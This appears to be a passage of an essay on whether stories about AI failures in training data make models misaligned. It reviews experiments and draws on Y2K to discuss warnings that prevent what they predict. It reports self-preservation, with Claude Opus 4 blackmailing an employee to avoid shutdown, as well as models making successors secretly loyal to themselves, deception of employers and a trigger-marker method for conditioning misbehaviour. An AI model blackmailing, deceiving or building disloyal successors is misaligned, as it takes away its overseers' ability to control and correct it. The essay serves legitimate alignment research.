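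The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between a good and a harmful action. One question came from a passage in AI 2027 in which Agent-4 designs its successor. The model had to choose between making its own successor loyal to the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model itself. For 2,671 questions, the artificial documents described similar situations, with thousands of documents per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

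| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus harmful AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about harmful AIs had little effect. They raised the rate by 6 points on situations that the model had read about thousands of times, and did not raise it on the others. With the extra documents, the model's score was close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two actions at random.

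The second row is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, because removing that writing lowered the rate by 14 to 18 points. But the word list removed nearly everything about AI, from product news to science fiction. Failure stories by researchers must have been a tiny part of what was removed, and the experiment can't show how much they contributed.

After post-training, and when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about harmful AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may find it easier to train away bad behaviour that a model has learned to recognise. Some of the damage did last when they added the documents about harmful AIs late in training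 instead of throughout. They trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI's researchers repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. They trained it on 230,000 of the documents and then taught it to reason about mathematics and code. They left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect. On the original questions, the three versions of the model ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller.

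In more realistic conversations, the model that had read about good AIs and the model that had read about harmful AIs behaved similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither. On one test, the model that had read about harmful AIs behaved better. When the models worked as agents, their average results did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures of any kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. The researchers also say they may have used too few documents.

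### Anthropic's blackmail test

The best-known example of this idea comes from an Anthropic test in which a model learns that an employee is about to shut it down and also finds evidence that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of the same work, concludes that Claude misbehaved because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not prepare it to act as an agent. Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, because safety training had taught the model only how Claude behaves.

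Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes the company's less cautious view that the behaviour came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The experiments support the cautious wording better. Training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had learned something fairly general. But the researchers report no test in which they removed the hostile fiction, and the training could have reduced blackmail even if that fiction hadn't caused it.

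### Stories about people

Stories can affect an AI's behavior even if they contain no AIs. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person advising another. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. When none of the stories included such advice, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

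Models also copied more from characters who resembled the assistant, adopting a helpful character's odd habits more readily than a dismissive one's. If this holds for longer stories, the quiet, competent assistant that deceives its employers in Karnofsky's story may be a more dangerous example than a killer robot.

Training text about users can also affect how a model interprets their requests. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on documents claiming that most people use AI to exploit others. The model then inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for models trained on other accounts of users. Training on text about misaligned AI did not produce the same pattern. Failure stories about terrorists or corrupt officials could therefore make models more likely to infer bad intentions from users' requests,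 an effect that stories about rogue AI may not have.

### From artificial documents to a published essay

A published failure story adds far less text to pretraining than the artificial documents in the study by Tice and colleagues, which filled about 5 billion tokens. A long story of 50,000 tokens would have to appear 100,000 times to match that, and a leading developer may train on far more text overall than the study did. A famous story does lead to summaries, reviews and arguments, so its total share is larger than its own length suggests. Even so, one author who decides not to publish will change very little.

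The training in *Story Imprinting* was also more concentrated than usual. The paper trained a finished model only on its stories, whereas a novel is normally one of billions of documents in a model's training data, and extensive post-training follows.

The effect on the most advanced models could be larger or smaller. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining has more influence on larger models. OpenAI's model was larger than theirs and showed smaller differences, but its training also differed in other ways. Geodesic Research, the group behind the study by Tice and colleagues, now thinks the most critical source of misalignment may be later training, in which models learn to complete long tasks by trial and error. If so, what models read about AI would be a secondary cause, and the main cause would be closer to Christiano's concern about rewarding high scores.

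### What developers can do about the text

Developers choose their models' training data, so they can do much more about this danger than writers can. They could, for example, filter out text about AI. In the small models, this reduced harmful choices, but it also left a model with almost no knowledge of the situations in which an AI might do harm. A model trained without any text about deception may fail to detect it in another AI that it is supposed to monitor.

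Adding accounts of well-behaved AIs worked better and didn't require removing anything. Developers can also add them late in pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1%, the finished model chose harmful actions 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they added them throughout. The models lost 2 to 4 percentage points on average in tests of general ability. The main limit, which OpenAI also found, is that good answers to questions about imaginary situations may not carry over to real work.

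The reasons in a story also seem to matter. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples in which it refused to misbehave, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained Claude's values, it fell to about 3%. Many of the helpful documents written by Tice and colleagues also show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. An author could describe the danger in full and still include an AI that sees a chance to cause harm and explains why it won't. This might help a model trained on the story, but a failure story wouldn't work well if every AI in it behaved that way.

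A newer method keeps the examples of bad behavior but labels them. Edward James Young describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a special mode, indicated by a marker that appears nowhere else. The model learned to misbehave when the marker was present and to behave well when it was absent. Developers would still need to show that nothing else can trigger the special mode.

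### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Forecasts can also prevent the outcomes they predict. Huang's interviewer mentions a theory that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election partly because forecasters made her victory look certain, so some of her supporters stayed home. The interviewer admits that this is an explanation after the fact. People who write failure stories hope to prevent the failures they describe, and if they succeed, they may seem to have been wrong.

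The Year 2000 computer problem is the standard example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they could process the year as 1900. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing such programs, at an estimated cost of hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. Little went wrong when the date arrived, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

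A quiet New Year is only weak evidence that a danger was imaginary if people had worked to remove it. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real. If it was real, a country that had repaired its computers would have a 90% chance of avoiding serious trouble, and a country that had done nothing would have a 10% chance. If it was imaginary, both would be fine. After a quiet night in the country that made repairs, the chance that the danger was real is still 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50), or about 47%. After a quiet night in the country that did nothing, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%.

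The useful evidence therefore comes from places that prepared less. Italy did much less than the United States and also had few serious problems, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions. This evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests, because Italian companies used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired.

Engineers could test the warnings more directly by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program. If a payroll system failed this test, the warning about that system was correct, even if little went wrong on the night itself. But that failure would not show that power stations would shut down or that cities would run out of food. Each further step needed its own evidence, as it does in a failure story about AI.

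AI companies can run a similar test by keeping older models. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Claude Opus 4 shows that the original warning was justified, though someone who examined only the newer models might think it was a false alarm. Comparing models also shows that one fix was too narrow. After training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did.

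Nobody can observe how the world would have gone if a problem had been left unfixed, so testing larger claims requires other records. In AI 2027, China steals an AI model called Agent-2. If no such theft happens, companies may have improved their security after reading warnings, or the thieves may never have been as capable as the story assumed. Records of attempted break-ins would help distinguish these explanations. If spies got far enough that the old defences would have failed, the warning was probably right.

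Forecasters can make this easier by publishing two probabilities in advance, such as a 40% chance of theft if security stays the same and 10% if companies improve it in specified ways. Critics could then use the figure that matches what the companies did and check, across many such forecasts, whether thefts happened about as often as predicted.
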